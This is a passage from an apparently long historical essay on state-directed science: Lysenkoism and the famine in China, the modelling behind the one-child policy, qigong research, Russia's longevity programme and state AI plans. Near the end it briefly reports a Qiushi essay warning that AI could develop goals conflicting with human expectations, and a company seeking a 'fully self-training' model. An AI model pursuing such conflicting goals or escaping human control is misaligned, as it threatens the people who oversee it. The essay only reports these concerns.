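The evidence that the alarm led to the internet, as some writers claim, is weak. New East Digital Archive states that the United States redoubled its work on ARPANET when it heard of the Soviet plans, and Santos Junior writes that the plans partly influenced the American network. But according to Peters, the administration reviewed Soviet cybernetics after the Cuban crisis and decided that it was not an urgent threat, and ARPANET did not begin operating until 1969. To show that the alarm affected funding, a historian would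 need a budget request or decision that cited the Soviet programme. Gerovitch describes a less direct effect, in which American officials rejected cybernetics in their rhetoric but kept developing it in narrowly defined research projects. That would have changed what Americans called the research, but not necessarily how much they spent on it.

In the 1970s Glushkov's opponents also used news from America to support their case. An article in the government newspaper *Izvestia* in March 1972 argued that American demand for computers had fallen, and economists returning from the United States told the Central Committee that computers were a passing fashion, like abstract painting. Glushkov suspected that the CIA had planted this idea to hold back the Soviet economy, but he offered no proof. He asked the science attaché at the Soviet embassy in Washington to report on how Americans used computers.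 The ambassador sent the report to Moscow, where every member of the Politburo received a copy.

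## China: Michurinist biology, population cybernetics and research on extraordinary powers, 1949–1999

China copied the Soviet ban on genetics and later dropped it. A Chinese engineer trained in Moscow then helped persuade the government to limit most couples to one child, whereas Soviet cyberneticians never got to run their country's economy. In the 1980s, China's most famous rocket scientist won state support for research on people who claimed to read with their ears.

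### Michurinist biology and the Qingdao symposium

Chinese communists began to promote Lysenko's Michurinist biology shortly before they founded the People's Republic in 1949. Soviet propaganda agencies supplied the literature. Luo Tianyu, a veteran Party member, led a team at the Ministry of Agriculture that published translations and invited Soviet speakers.

University biologists could ignore the campaign until Luo tried to force the doctrine on a university in Beijing. The geneticist C. C. Li, who taught there, had translated Lysenko's *Heredity and Its Variability* into Chinese from Theodosius Dobzhansky's English version, perhaps to find out where genetics in China was heading. Li fled Beijing on 8 March 1950. *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li* quotes his complaint that "one must declare that he is loyal to Lysenkoism" or escape.

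The Party criticised Luo's methods but kept his doctrine. On 29 June 1952 its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed an article about his political errors and a call to uphold Michurin's line in biology. The Central Committee supported a ban on Western genetics in teaching, research and publishing. It expected Michurinist biology to raise harvests during the first Five-Year Plan and saw no practical use for genetics. Western-trained geneticists lost their chance to work on Chinese agriculture. When the botanist Hu Xiansu criticised Lysenko's theory of species in a 1955 textbook, officials had the unsold copies destroyed.

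The ban lasted only four years. By 1956 the Central Committee wanted to depend less on Soviet advisers and make better use of Chinese scientists. Soviet and East German biologists had also begun to attack Lysenko's ideas, and Chinese readers could follow the Soviet debate in a 21-volume series of translations. According to *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (Long, 1993), Mao Zedong prompted the symposium that brought the two camps together in Qingdao in August 1956. Yu Guangyuan, of the Party's Propaganda Department, gave the opening and closing speeches. The Party then ruled that scientists should settle scientific disputes themselves and that no school should have a monopoly.

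The Soviet government took another eight years to reach that point. Genetics in China had recovered by the mid-1960s, largely under Tan Jiazhen, a former student of Dobzhansky's. But the Party could withdraw the freedom it had granted, and Borinskaya and colleagues note that geneticists soon suffered persecution again, along with other scientists.

### Close planting and the famine

Lysenko's ideas survived in farming. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to reach full communism within a few years by organising peasants into huge communes and rapidly expanding industry. Officials ordered farmers to sow crops much more densely than usual, which fit Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete. Johan Fourie's *What was the Great Leap Forward?* traces close planting to pseudo-scientists whom Mao brought in from the Soviet Union.

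Denser sowing can raise a harvest where there is bare soil between the plants. Beyond a certain density, the plants shade one another, run short of water and nutrients, and grow thin stems that fall over. The extra seed also uses up grain that people could have eaten.

Local officials reported enormous harvests, which people called "satellites" after Sputnik. Qian Xuesen, an American-trained rocket engineer who led China's missile programme, gave such claims some scientific support. In June 1958 he argued in a newspaper that if plants used 30 per cent of the sunlight falling on a field, and a fifth of what they made was edible, grain yields could be over twenty times the 15,000 kilograms per hectare then reported. The reported yield was already inflated, and crops store at most a few per cent of the sunlight they receive.

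Tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959–61. EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists close planting and deep ploughing among the worst farm policies of the time. But none of the explanations that Schmalzer (2019) surveys in *China's Great Leap Famine* puts Lysenko's theory at the centre. The economist Y. Y. Kueh partly blames bad weather but gives at least as much weight to cuts in farmland and the amount of grain the state took. Felix Wemheuer sees the famine as an extreme case of a long struggle between the state and peasants over grain. Others stress the loss of peasants' right to leave collectives, the diversion of resources to industry, or political violence.

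Close planting can explain lost grain on the fields where farmers practised it, but not why officials went on collecting grain from starving villages. Lysenko's ideas may have done more harm indirectly, by making reports of record harvests seem plausible. Leaders who believed those reports had less reason to protect farmland or reduce deliveries to the state. But local officials had strong political reasons to exaggerate their harvests even without his ideas.

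Mao's own doctrine probably mattered more. He believed that revolutionary will could overcome material limits, so officials could treat hunger as a fault in people's thinking. Schmalzer cites a *People's Daily* article of August 1957 about a county in Shanxi where 90 per cent of commune members had complained of a grain shortage. After "education" and discussion, but no extra grain, only 10 per cent still said they were short.

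### Song Jian's population model

Mao's campaigns wrecked sociology and demography, while most defence scientists could keep working. According to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010), this allowed Song Jian, a Soviet-trained cybernetics specialist and protégé of Qian, to move from a missile laboratory into population analysis.

Song used a standard equation that follows each age group through time. Sun and Guo (2005), in *Solving Optimal Feedback Control of Chinese Population Dynamics by Viscosity Solution Approach*, set out the version he later published with Yu Jingyuan. If p(r, t) is the number of people aged r at time t, and μ(r) is the death rate at that age, then:

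∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r) p(r, t)

This means that this year's 30-year-olds are last year's 29-year-olds minus those who died. A second equation gives the number of newborns:

p(0, t) = β(t) ∫ k(r) h(r) p(r, t) dr

Here k(r) is the proportion of people aged r who are women, and h(r) describes how births are spread over the childbearing years. β(t) is the number of children an average woman would have in her lifetime at the birth rates of year t. Once the starting population and the death rates are fixed, only β can change the result.

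Song treated β like a missile's steering, which feedback adjusts to keep the missile on course. Sun and Guo later used the same model, letting β vary between 1 and 3. They had a computer search for the values that would bring the population closest to a target age structure after 25 years without moving β too far from 2.

The model has no migration, and death rates depend only on age. It also omits incomes, schooling, the wishes of couples and the cost of forcing them to comply. Its most doubtful assumption is that a government can set β at will. In 1980 a new marriage law made it easier to marry young, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Fertility rose again in 1981 and 1982, despite the new limits on births.

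The arithmetic itself was sound. The Harvard demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated in *Population and Employment in China* (1982) that even if couples had immediately started having only enough children to replace themselves, the population would have passed 1.5 billion by 2075, because so many people were young.

Song's inputs were weaker. He and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned that the population was on course to reach 4.26 billion by 2080. Reaching that figure from about a billion in 1980 would require growth of about 1.45 per cent a year for a century, close to the 1975 rate. But births per woman had already fallen from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

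His target was also questionable. Song's group claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, when it already had nearly a billion people. Reaching it would require women to average closer to one child than two. According to Whyte's *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (2015), Song's alarm came from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, an international group that warned of exhausted resources. How he came across such ideas is uncertain. According to the essay *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, his name is missing from the proceedings of a 1978 Helsinki congress that he may have attended.

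### Who decided on one child?

In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, rejecting the American media's picture of a policy invented by a repressive communist regime. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she describes how Song arbitrarily modified the Club of Rome's work, redefined the population problem and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only one. He had the resources of defence science and the confidence of an elite scientist, and his arguments broke a political deadlock. Marketplace (2010), summarising her book *Just One Child*, reports that his computer projections "wowed" the audience at key meetings.

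Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, give politics more weight. China had enforced limits on births since the early 1970s, often by pressing women to have abortions. Its leaders were considering a one-child rule in 1978, before Song's projections appeared, because they wanted income per person to rise faster. In their account, Song gave the leaders a scientific-sounding justification for something they already wanted. The dates support this. Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979, and several provinces began restricting couples to one child late that year, according to *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*. The national announcement came on 25 September 1980.

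But Song's target of 700 million people may have ruled out a milder policy. Whyte cites a study showing that China could have met its official aim of staying under 1.2 billion people in 2000 with a two-child limit and a minimum marriage age of 25. That limit was too loose only if the population had to shrink to Song's target. Political leaders seem to have decided that births must fall further, and Song's projections made the strictest option look necessary.

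Marxism would have counted against the one-child policy if leaders had applied it strictly. Marx attacked Thomas Malthus, the English economist who blamed poverty on population growth, and in 1949 Mao called China's large population "a very good thing". Mao had changed his mind by 1957, but Deng Xiaoping's government still took care not to appear to endorse Malthus. After Mao's death, science had more authority than doctrine on such questions, and missile engineers had the most authority.

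Officials enforced the policy brutally. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many under coercion. Officials later claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced this figure to a study that extended the 1950–70 birth-rate trend in a straight line to get 338 million births prevented between 1970 and 1998. Officials then moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the total. The study assumed that without birth limits China would have had 28 births per thousand people in 1998, but the average in 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits had fallen to 22 by then.

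Critics had little chance of changing the one-child policy. Yi Fuxian, a scientist in Wisconsin who campaigned against it, writes in the Taipei Times (2026) that officials banned his book, which predicted low fertility, and raised the 2000 census's fertility rate from 1.22 to 1.8. Some adjustment was reasonable because families hid births, but the officials making it had an interest in the result. In 2007 a spokesman for the family-planning commission said that a rate of 1.2 would make the policy unnecessary. The government did not announce the end of the one-child limit until October 2015.

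### Qian Xuesen and "human body science"

Qian Xuesen used his standing to support much weaker claims. In March 1979 the *Sichuan Daily* reported that a 12-year-old boy, Tang Yu, could read writing on paper held to his ear. Investigators from Sichuan Medical College concluded that he was peeking, and the *People's Daily* ridiculed the story. But newspapers reported more such children, and a Shanghai science magazine, *Ziran zazhi*, published favourable studies and held a conference.

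Qian visited the magazine in June 1980 and encouraged its editors. He proposed a new discipline, "human body science", to study these "extraordinary powers" together with traditional medicine and qigong, breathing and mental exercises said to direct a vital energy called *qi*.

In April 1982 the Propaganda Department told the press neither to publicise nor to criticise the powers. Qian wrote to the department on 5 May, guaranteeing on his "Party spirit" (*dangxing*, a translation of the Soviet *partiinost'*) that they were real. The department then let a small number of scientists continue their research. At Qingdao the Party had told scientists to settle their disputes by open argument, but now it allowed the research while discouraging public criticism of it.

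Much of the research on extraordinary powers took place at Beijing's Institute of Space Medico-Engineering, known as the 507 Institute, which studied how people cope with space flight. It employed Zhang Baosheng, who claimed to move pills through the walls of sealed bottles. The military funded the institute, so the state's spending on this research is hard to estimate. In the later 1980s a retired general, Zhang Zhenhuan, headed national societies for qigong and human body science. Qigong masters sold tickets to lectures that filled stadiums.

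The institute's researchers filmed Zhang's pills with a high-speed camera. The film is weak evidence that no trick was involved, because a conjuror can prepare the bottle or swap the pill before filming begins. Scientists at Tsinghua University reported that the qigong master Yan Xin had changed the structure of water from up to 2,000 kilometres away. Qian praised the result as a world first, but independent laboratories have not confirmed it.

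In 1988 a group of North American sceptics, including the magician James Randi, tested a qigong master who said he could make a patient move from another room. They tossed a coin to decide when he should send his *qi*. The patient's movements did not match the times he sent it.

Yu Guangyuan, who had spoken at Qingdao in 1956, became the best-known Chinese critic of the research. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had worked on nuclear weapons, also attacked it. Neither could end it while Qian and senior defence officials protected it.

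The growth of Falun Gong, a qigong movement with its own moral and religious teaching, changed official policy. Li Hongzhi founded it in 1992, and it belonged to the official qigong society until he withdrew it in 1996. In April 1999 He Zuoxiu criticised the movement in a Tianjin magazine, and followers protested in the city. On 25 April about 10,000 followers gathered outside the leaders' compound in Beijing. That night President Jiang Zemin wrote to his colleagues, asking whether the Party's Marxism, materialism and atheism were unable to defeat what Falun Gong taught.

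The government banned Falun Gong on 22 July 1999, detained many of its followers, and later closed other large qigong organisations. It condemned the movement in its propaganda as superstition and pseudoscience. Critics had said the same about extraordinary powers for twenty years, but the government acted only after a mass movement had shown it could organise without the Party.

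## Russia's state longevity programme, 2000s–2026

Journalists describe Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist and close friend of President Vladimir Putin, as the patron of the Russian state's present campaign against ageing. He heads the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre named after the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project. The role they describe resembles that of Qian Xuesen, whose reputation as a rocket scientist protected research that few other scientists believed in. But much of the research in the Russian campaign is ordinary medicine, which laboratories in many countries also pursue.

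### The national project

On 14 February 2024 Putin announced a national project called "New Health Preservation Technologies". National projects are large government programmes, which he introduced in 2005 for areas such as agriculture, education and health. Deputy prime minister Tatyana Golikova presented the details on 16 May (Reiter, Titov and Panyushkin, 2024, *Bridges, Roads, Education -- Immortality!*). Officials said the project would save 175,000 lives by 2030, and that by then one treatment in ten would use new technologies or products. It started on 1 January 2025 and runs to the end of 2030.

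An official outline divides the project into five parts: ageing research, the management of medical research, new drugs and devices, neurotechnology and bioprinting, and increased domestic production of medicines. The ageing part should produce five technologies for "active longevity", seven products made from living cells, and ways to measure a person's biological age (how far the body has aged compared with other people's). Most of the targets for 2030 concern independence from foreign suppliers. By then, Russian factories should make 90 per cent of the drugs on the state's list of vital medicines and 40 per cent of medical devices.

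The project committee first met in January 2025. According to GxP News' *The government held its first meeting* (2025), the state would support clinical research in fields including cancer, heart attacks, pain, diabetes, lung disease and slowing the ageing of cells.

### What the 2 trillion rubles cover

News reports such as The Moscow Times' *Russia Develops ‘Anti-Aging Vaccine’ Targeting Cellular Aging* often give the project a budget of more than 2 trillion rubles, or about $26 billion. The Finance Ministry's figures are far smaller. The 2025 amounts below come from its guide to the 2025–2027 budget, and the later ones from its guide to the 2026–2028 draft budget, *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (Минфин России, 2025). The second row shows a sister project, "Long and Active Life", which pays to treat common diseases such as cancer and heart disease.

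| Federal spending (billion rubles) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Health Preservation Technologies | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Long and Active Life | 369.6 | 274.2 | 284.9 | 344.3 |

At this rate, New Health Preservation Technologies would receive about 35 billion rubles over its six years, less than 2 per cent of the reported sum, and Long and Active Life would receive about 1.9 trillion. The 2 trillion therefore probably covers both projects, though the news reports do not explain the figure. It could instead be for New Health Preservation Technologies alone if it includes money from companies and regional governments, but they would have to spend more than fifty times as much as the federal government.

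Ageing research gets only part of the smaller budget. The ministry's guide for 2025–2027 lists healthy longevity among the project's aims, but it divides the money among three parts of the project that do not include the one on longevity. Scientists may also get money for this work through their institutes or the federal genetics programme, so the total is uncertain.

The whole project's federal funding for 2026 comes to about $56 million at the exchange rate the Finance Ministry assumed for that year. Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, calls Putin's programme "modest" and reports that the American government agency ARPA-H allocated $144 million in March 2026 to measuring ageing and testing drugs against it, though that money may be spread over several years. Altos Labs, a private company, raised $3 billion.

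### The RAGE therapy

On 23 April 2026 the deputy science minister, Denis Sekirinsky, said that Russian scientists were developing a gene therapy to slow cell ageing by blocking a receptor called RAGE. Officials have called it a "vaccine against aging". Unlike a vaccine, which trains the immune system, a gene therapy delivers genetic material into cells, in this case presumably to stop them from making the receptor.

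RAGE is the receptor for advanced glycation end products, damaged molecules that form when sugars in the body react slowly with proteins and fats. They build up with age, and faster in people with diabetes. When they attach to RAGE on the surface of a cell, the cell switches on genes that cause inflammation. Inflammation makes the cell produce more RAGE, so the process can keep itself going.

Mice that lack the receptor RAGE, or receive a decoy that catches the damaged molecules, develop milder forms of several complications of diabetes. This is good evidence that the receptor contributes to disease. Sekirinsky went further, saying that activating it "launches the aging of the cell". Cells also age for other reasons, including DNA damage, so blocking one receptor would at best slow part of the process.

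Results in people are discouraging. The American company vTv Therapeutics reported in 2018 that azeliragon, a pill that blocks RAGE, had not slowed decline in patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. A gene therapy might block the receptor more completely or reach different tissues, but it would be harder to stop if it caused harm.

In the remarks reported by the state news agency TASS, Sekirinsky described an aim but gave no results from animals or patients. In October 2026 *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the government's newspaper, reported that specialists at the ageing institute of the Petrovsky surgery centre in Moscow had found a way to act on one cause of chronic inflammation in old age. This may be part of the same work, since the newspaper also named the build-up of damaged molecules as a cause.

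### Printed organs, pigs and cold chambers

A bioprinter builds tissue by depositing living cells and a supporting gel in a chosen pattern. *Who wants to live forever?*, an investigation by Meduza and the Russian unit of Radio Free Europe, traces Russian bioprinting to 3D Bioprinting Solutions, a private company that Alexander Ostrovsky founded in 2013. The company made a mouse thyroid construct in 2015, and in 2018 one of its printers produced human cartilage and a mouse thyroid in space. In December 2023, doctors at a Moscow military hospital printed a skin substitute directly onto a patient's wound.

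The main obstacle to printing a kidney or a liver is blood supply, because cells die if they are more than a fraction of a millimetre from it. These tissues avoid the problem because cartilage has no blood vessels, printed skin is thin, and a mouse's thyroid is tiny. A human kidney needs a dense network of vessels, down to the finest capillaries, that connects to the patient's own arteries and works from the first hour. Nobody has printed a human kidney, but Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that oversees the field, hopes to print complex human organs by 2030.

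The state also wants organs from miniature pigs, on a similar timetable. Scientists elsewhere have tried two methods. The first is to edit a pig's genes so that the human immune system attacks its organs less strongly. American surgeons have transplanted kidneys from such pigs into living patients since 2024, and some worked for months. The second, less advanced method is to grow an organ from human cells inside a pig embryo. Chinese researchers reported in 2023 that they had grown early-stage kidneys this way for up to 28 days. Russia aims to grow human organs inside pigs, as in the second method, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

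The same article lists exposure to very low temperatures, or cryotherapy, among the methods of Putin's campaign. It gives the example of Putin advising the Austrian chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, in 2018 to try standing in a chamber cooled to about −110 °C. The official outline of the national project does not include cryotherapy. American regulators warned in 2016 that the chambers' health benefits lacked evidence and that users risked frostbite. No trial has shown that the chambers lengthen life.

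Other Russian work follows international trends more closely. *Izvestia* reported that researchers at a forum in July 2026 presented treatments based on gene therapy and on exosomes, tiny packets that cells release, and described a planned drug for age-related muscle loss. In November the newspaper reported that Anastasia Efimenko of Moscow State University considered stem cells and Yamanaka factors promising. Yamanaka factors are proteins that can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state, and laboratories in several countries are trying to use them briefly to make cells younger while preserving their specialised functions.

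The Wall Street Journal notes that Putin's circle has published little peer-reviewed research in major international journals. Ostrovsky, who left Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, concludes that without publications "there are no real results". That is too strong as a general rule, since companies and military laboratories often keep results secret, but outside scientists cannot check unpublished results. Ostrovsky knows the Russian field better than almost anyone, but he also has reason for resentment, as acquaintances told Meduza that he had sold his company under "pressure from above".

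### How the agenda was set

Before Kovalchuk, the best-known supplier of anti-ageing ideas to the Kremlin was Vladimir Khavinson, a St Petersburg gerontologist who died in 2024 at the age of 77. He sold peptides, short chains of amino acids, which he had first extracted from cattle tissue. Paper's *He promised to extend the lives of his clients to 120 years* (2024) reports his claim that the Soviet defence ministry ordered the research in the 1970s. Putin gave him one of the country's highest awards. Khavinson said he wanted Putin to live longer because losing him would cause a crisis in the country.

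Kovalchuk had the advantage of an institute, which carried out a project to decode the "Russian genome" in 2009. He also oversees the federal genetics programme, in which Putin's elder daughter, the endocrinologist Maria Vorontsova, plays a leading part. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that the national project came from "an obsession amplified by lobbying", and three sources in all named Kovalchuk as its likely initiator. They spoke anonymously, and no published document confirms their account.

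Putin announced the project in February 2024, but the Health Ministry wrote to research institutes only in early June, asking for proposals on cell ageing, memory and the senses, the ageing immune system, and bioprinting. A doctor at a national research centre said he had never seen such a letter, because officials normally discuss a programme with specialists before adopting it. A researcher in Moscow said that "the higher-ups set the task" and officials then scrambled to fulfil it.

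Soviet officials similarly ordered vernalization before specialists had tested it, but the consequences for scientists are milder today. The ministry asked for ideas in broad areas and did not prescribe a theory. On 16 September 2026 the health minister, Mikhail Murashko, said publicly that no drug was yet guaranteed to prevent ageing, Vesti.ru reported.

In November 2026, Kovalchuk's Kurchatov Institute and the Petrovsky surgery centre set up a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates, according to Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026). Kovalchuk said his institute kept more than 7,000 monkeys of 22 species and was examining animals aged from 18 to over 30. Old monkeys are useful because they develop many of the same diseases as old people, and few countries have so many.

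The Russian Science Foundation, which awards grants on application, began spending more on ageing earlier. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* counts seven projects on ageing in 2016–2020 and 43 in 2021–2025. Minimum spending rose from 21 million to 172 million rubles, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research*. Both totals equal the number of projects multiplied by the smallest annual grant of the time, 3 million and then 4 million rubles. Grants are often larger and can run for several years, so the true sums are probably higher. Even several times as much would be small for a foundation that had about 40 billion rubles to spend in 2025 alone.

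The foundation awarded 34 of the 43 grants between 2021 and 2023, before Putin announced the national project, so his announcement cannot explain most of the growth. Officials may already have been hinting at the subject, or more scientists may have chosen it because the field was growing abroad.

Vorontsova's case looks more like patronage. In 2025 she won a grant for research on cell renewal and healthy longevity under a programme for "world-class" laboratories, which pays up to 30 million rubles, while the foundation's main grants pay 4 to 7 million a year. The exiled science magazine T-Invariant found that her work had far fewer citations than that of the other winners. Citation counts are a crude measure, especially across fields, but hers do not explain why she received more than most.

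### Is cosmism behind it?

Post-Soviet Russia has no official equivalent of Marxism-Leninism, and its constitution forbids a state ideology. Some nationalists would like cosmism to take that role. The Izborsky Club, a circle of conservative writers and politicians founded in 2012 around the novelist Alexander Prokhanov, has promoted it as a Russian alternative to Western transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Putin's remark to Xi Jinping in September 2025 that people might "even achieve immortality" and a project to replace worn-out organs both seem consistent with cosmism.

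The official outline of the national project covers technological sovereignty, imports and production, and contains no cosmist language. This is only weak evidence against cosmist influence, since even an official who had read Fedorov would be unlikely to mention resurrecting the dead in a budget document. To show that cosmism influenced the project, a historian would need evidence that a member of the club, or a text it had promoted, helped shape the decision.

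Kovalchuk's public remarks suggest a different worldview. In 2015 he warned the upper house of parliament that foreign elites were trying to create a "servant" human being with limited self-awareness, whose reproduction they would control. He has also spoken of biological weapons that would attack only Russians. He shares the Izborsky Club's distrust of Western plans to alter human beings, but unlike Fedorov, who wanted all nations to unite against death, he is concerned with Russia's survival among enemies. He is cautious about immortality, saying that it is "difficult to discuss" but that doctors will become better at repairing people.

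Vorontsova's reasons are more general. In October 2026, according to the Greek news site TyposThes, she predicted that humanity's "existential fear of death" would push health services to solve the problem within 10 to 20 years. The Israeli news site ynet reported that she hopes people will first live to 85 or 90 and then exceed biological limits. An investor in California could say the same, and the fear of death can be explained without Russian philosophy.

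The research also looks much like research elsewhere. If cosmism had determined the topics, we would expect some that only Russia pursues. Bioprinting, for example, spread in the mid-2000s, mostly through Western laboratories, and the Russian company that took it up was a chain of medical testing laboratories looking for a new business.

Golikova gave a demographic reason for the project, and Russian men do die early. Their life expectancy is about 68 years, compared with 76 in the United States and over 80 in much of western Europe. But most of this gap comes from deaths in middle age from heart disease, alcohol and accidents, and since 2022 the war in Ukraine has killed many younger men. A source in the pharmaceutical industry told Meduza that the diseases in the ministry's letter matter most in countries where people reach old age, and that many Russians do not live to draw a pension.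 Demography therefore explains the large budget of Long and Active Life better than it explains the research on printing organs.

The leaders' age partly explains the attention to those more speculative ideas. Putin is 74, and most of his closest allies are over 70. Doctors and researchers made the same connection, calling the project "the whims of an aging Politburo" and complaining that they had to treat "old fogies" during a war. But not all old leaders in other countries have set up such projects. Kovalchuk could turn Putin's personal interest into a state programme because he already ran a large institute and could speak to the president directly. Most of the topics came from foreign research, and the sanctions that followed the invasion gave officials a reason to describe those topics as a matter of national independence.

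### What would count as success by 2030

Saving 175,000 lives in six years would mean about 29,000 fewer deaths a year, or 1.6 per cent of the roughly 1.8 million deaths in Russia each year. Deaths often rise or fall by more than that from one year to the next. To show that the project had saved these people, officials would have to estimate how many would have died without it. China's officials faced the same problem when they claimed to have prevented 400 million births, and they chose an assumption that favoured their claim.

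The official plan for Long and Active Life sets a life expectancy target of 78 years by 2030 and 81 by 2036, which is easier to check. But life expectancy could reach 78 because people drink less or receive better treatment for heart disease, even if every experiment on ageing fails.

The project aims for 10 per cent of its studies to end with a new product in use in 2027, and 50 per cent in 2030. Worldwide, only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Officials could reach 50 per cent by choosing safe projects, such as copies of existing medicines, or by counting loosely what is "in use". Scientists who attempted something as uncertain as a RAGE therapy would lower the share.

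Golikova said in May 2025 that tests of biological age would come in 2026–2027 and drugs to rejuvenate cells in 2028–2030, according to Interfax's *Russian scientists plan to start using medications to rejuvenate aging cells* (2025). A drug could reach patients by then, but doctors could not yet know whether it lengthened life. Suppose that 12 per cent of a group of older volunteers would normally die within four years, and that a drug prevents a tenth of those deaths, leaving 10.8 per cent. The usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference gives the number of people needed in each group:

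n ≈ 7.84 × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.108 × 0.892) ÷ (0.12 − 0.108)² ≈ 11,000

The trial would need about 22,000 people, half of whom would not receive the drug, and if it began in 2028 it would end in 2032. Before then, researchers could show only that the drug was safe, helped patients with a particular disease, or improved a measure of biological age. Nobody has yet confirmed that improving such a measure delays death.

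By 2030 the RAGE project should therefore have published animal results, registered a human trial that outside scientists can follow, and reported on its safety. Several people in the field doubt it will get even that far. A source in the pharmaceutical industry did not expect meaningful results soon, and a source close to the Kremlin said new drugs cost billions of rubles, more than a national project could afford in wartime. Mikhail Batin, a businessman who campaigned for life extension in Russia for more than twenty years before emigrating, asks who would do the work, since he considers Russian research on ageing extremely poor.

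Most of these critics spoke anonymously to news organisations that the Russian government has outlawed, or after leaving the country, while scientists who speak to state newspapers have reason to sound hopeful, so neither group is a fair sample. On 2 November 2026 Murashko again said that no universal life-extending drug existed, and added that many countries were looking for one, RT reported. Bioprinting will be easier to judge, because by the end of 2030 it will be clear whether surgeons have transplanted a printed kidney or liver that keeps a patient alive.

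## Which AI governments pay for: China, the United States and Russia, 2017–2026

The governments of China, the United States and Russia all describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between nations, and each links it to an official picture of the future. But companies pay for most of the work, which limits how much any government can steer it.

### China's plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council wanted China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. It gave economic growth and national security as its main reasons. It also expected AI to detect changes in the public mood early, and called the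 technology irreplaceable for keeping society stable. Soviet officials of the 1960s had also hoped cybernetics would help them manage society.

The planners listed eight lines of basic research instead of committing to one theory. These included brain-inspired computing, swarm intelligence (many simple agents acting together) and systems that combine people with machines. They did not list large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind those models, only a month earlier.

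In August 2025 the State Council moved the emphasis from invention to use with its "AI Plus" initiative, which set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. Such a target measures how widely people use AI, so local officials can meet it whether or not AI helps anyone, much as Soviet officials met targets for hectares of vernalized wheat. In October 2025 the Party's leaders set out proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that named embodied AI, quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces and sixth-generation mobile networks as new sources of growth.

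Much of China's public money for AI goes through investment funds. In May 2024 the state raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry, and in January 2025 state investors set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) fund for AI. That March officials announced a venture capital fund for AI, quantum technology and hydrogen, which they expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years. These funds buy shares and hope for a return, so their totals are not comparable with an annual research budget.

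### Embodied AI and other routes to general intelligence

Embodied AI controls a physical body, such as a robot, and learns from contact with the world. China has practical reasons to favour it. Chinese factories already make most of the parts and would be the first customers, and the country's workforce is shrinking.

Some Chinese scientists also have a theoretical reason. They doubt that a machine can become generally intelligent by learning from text. One of them is Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to head the government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He wants to build agents that learn many tasks from little data and act on their own values. In 2023 he urged the state to pursue general AI as it had once pursued "two bombs, one satellite", the weapons programme in which Qian Xuesen led the work on missiles.

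Chinese officials support a home-grown rival to large language models but have not banned the models themselves, whereas the Soviet state backed Lysenko and banned genetics. Chinese companies build some of the best large language models. Since October 2022, American export controls have also kept the most advanced chips out of China, so methods that need less computing power are attractive whatever their philosophy.

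Official support has also steered private investment. In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar, and that a bubble might form. But DeepSeek, whose cheap language model alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and did not need to be part of a state plan.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The essay warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The essay does not call for a slowdown.

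AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. That month China released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, said in an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that the framework covers the risk of losing control of AI.

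We cannot yet tell whether the essay will affect the research agenda. If it does, we would expect the state to spend more on research into controlling AI, or to restrain companies that want AI to improve itself. One such company is Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, which wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### American dominance and the Genesis Mission

In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Donald Trump made "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. His officials proposed fewer regulations, more data centres and more exports of American AI. Hendrix (2025) noted in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* that they also called scientific datasets a "national strategic asset".

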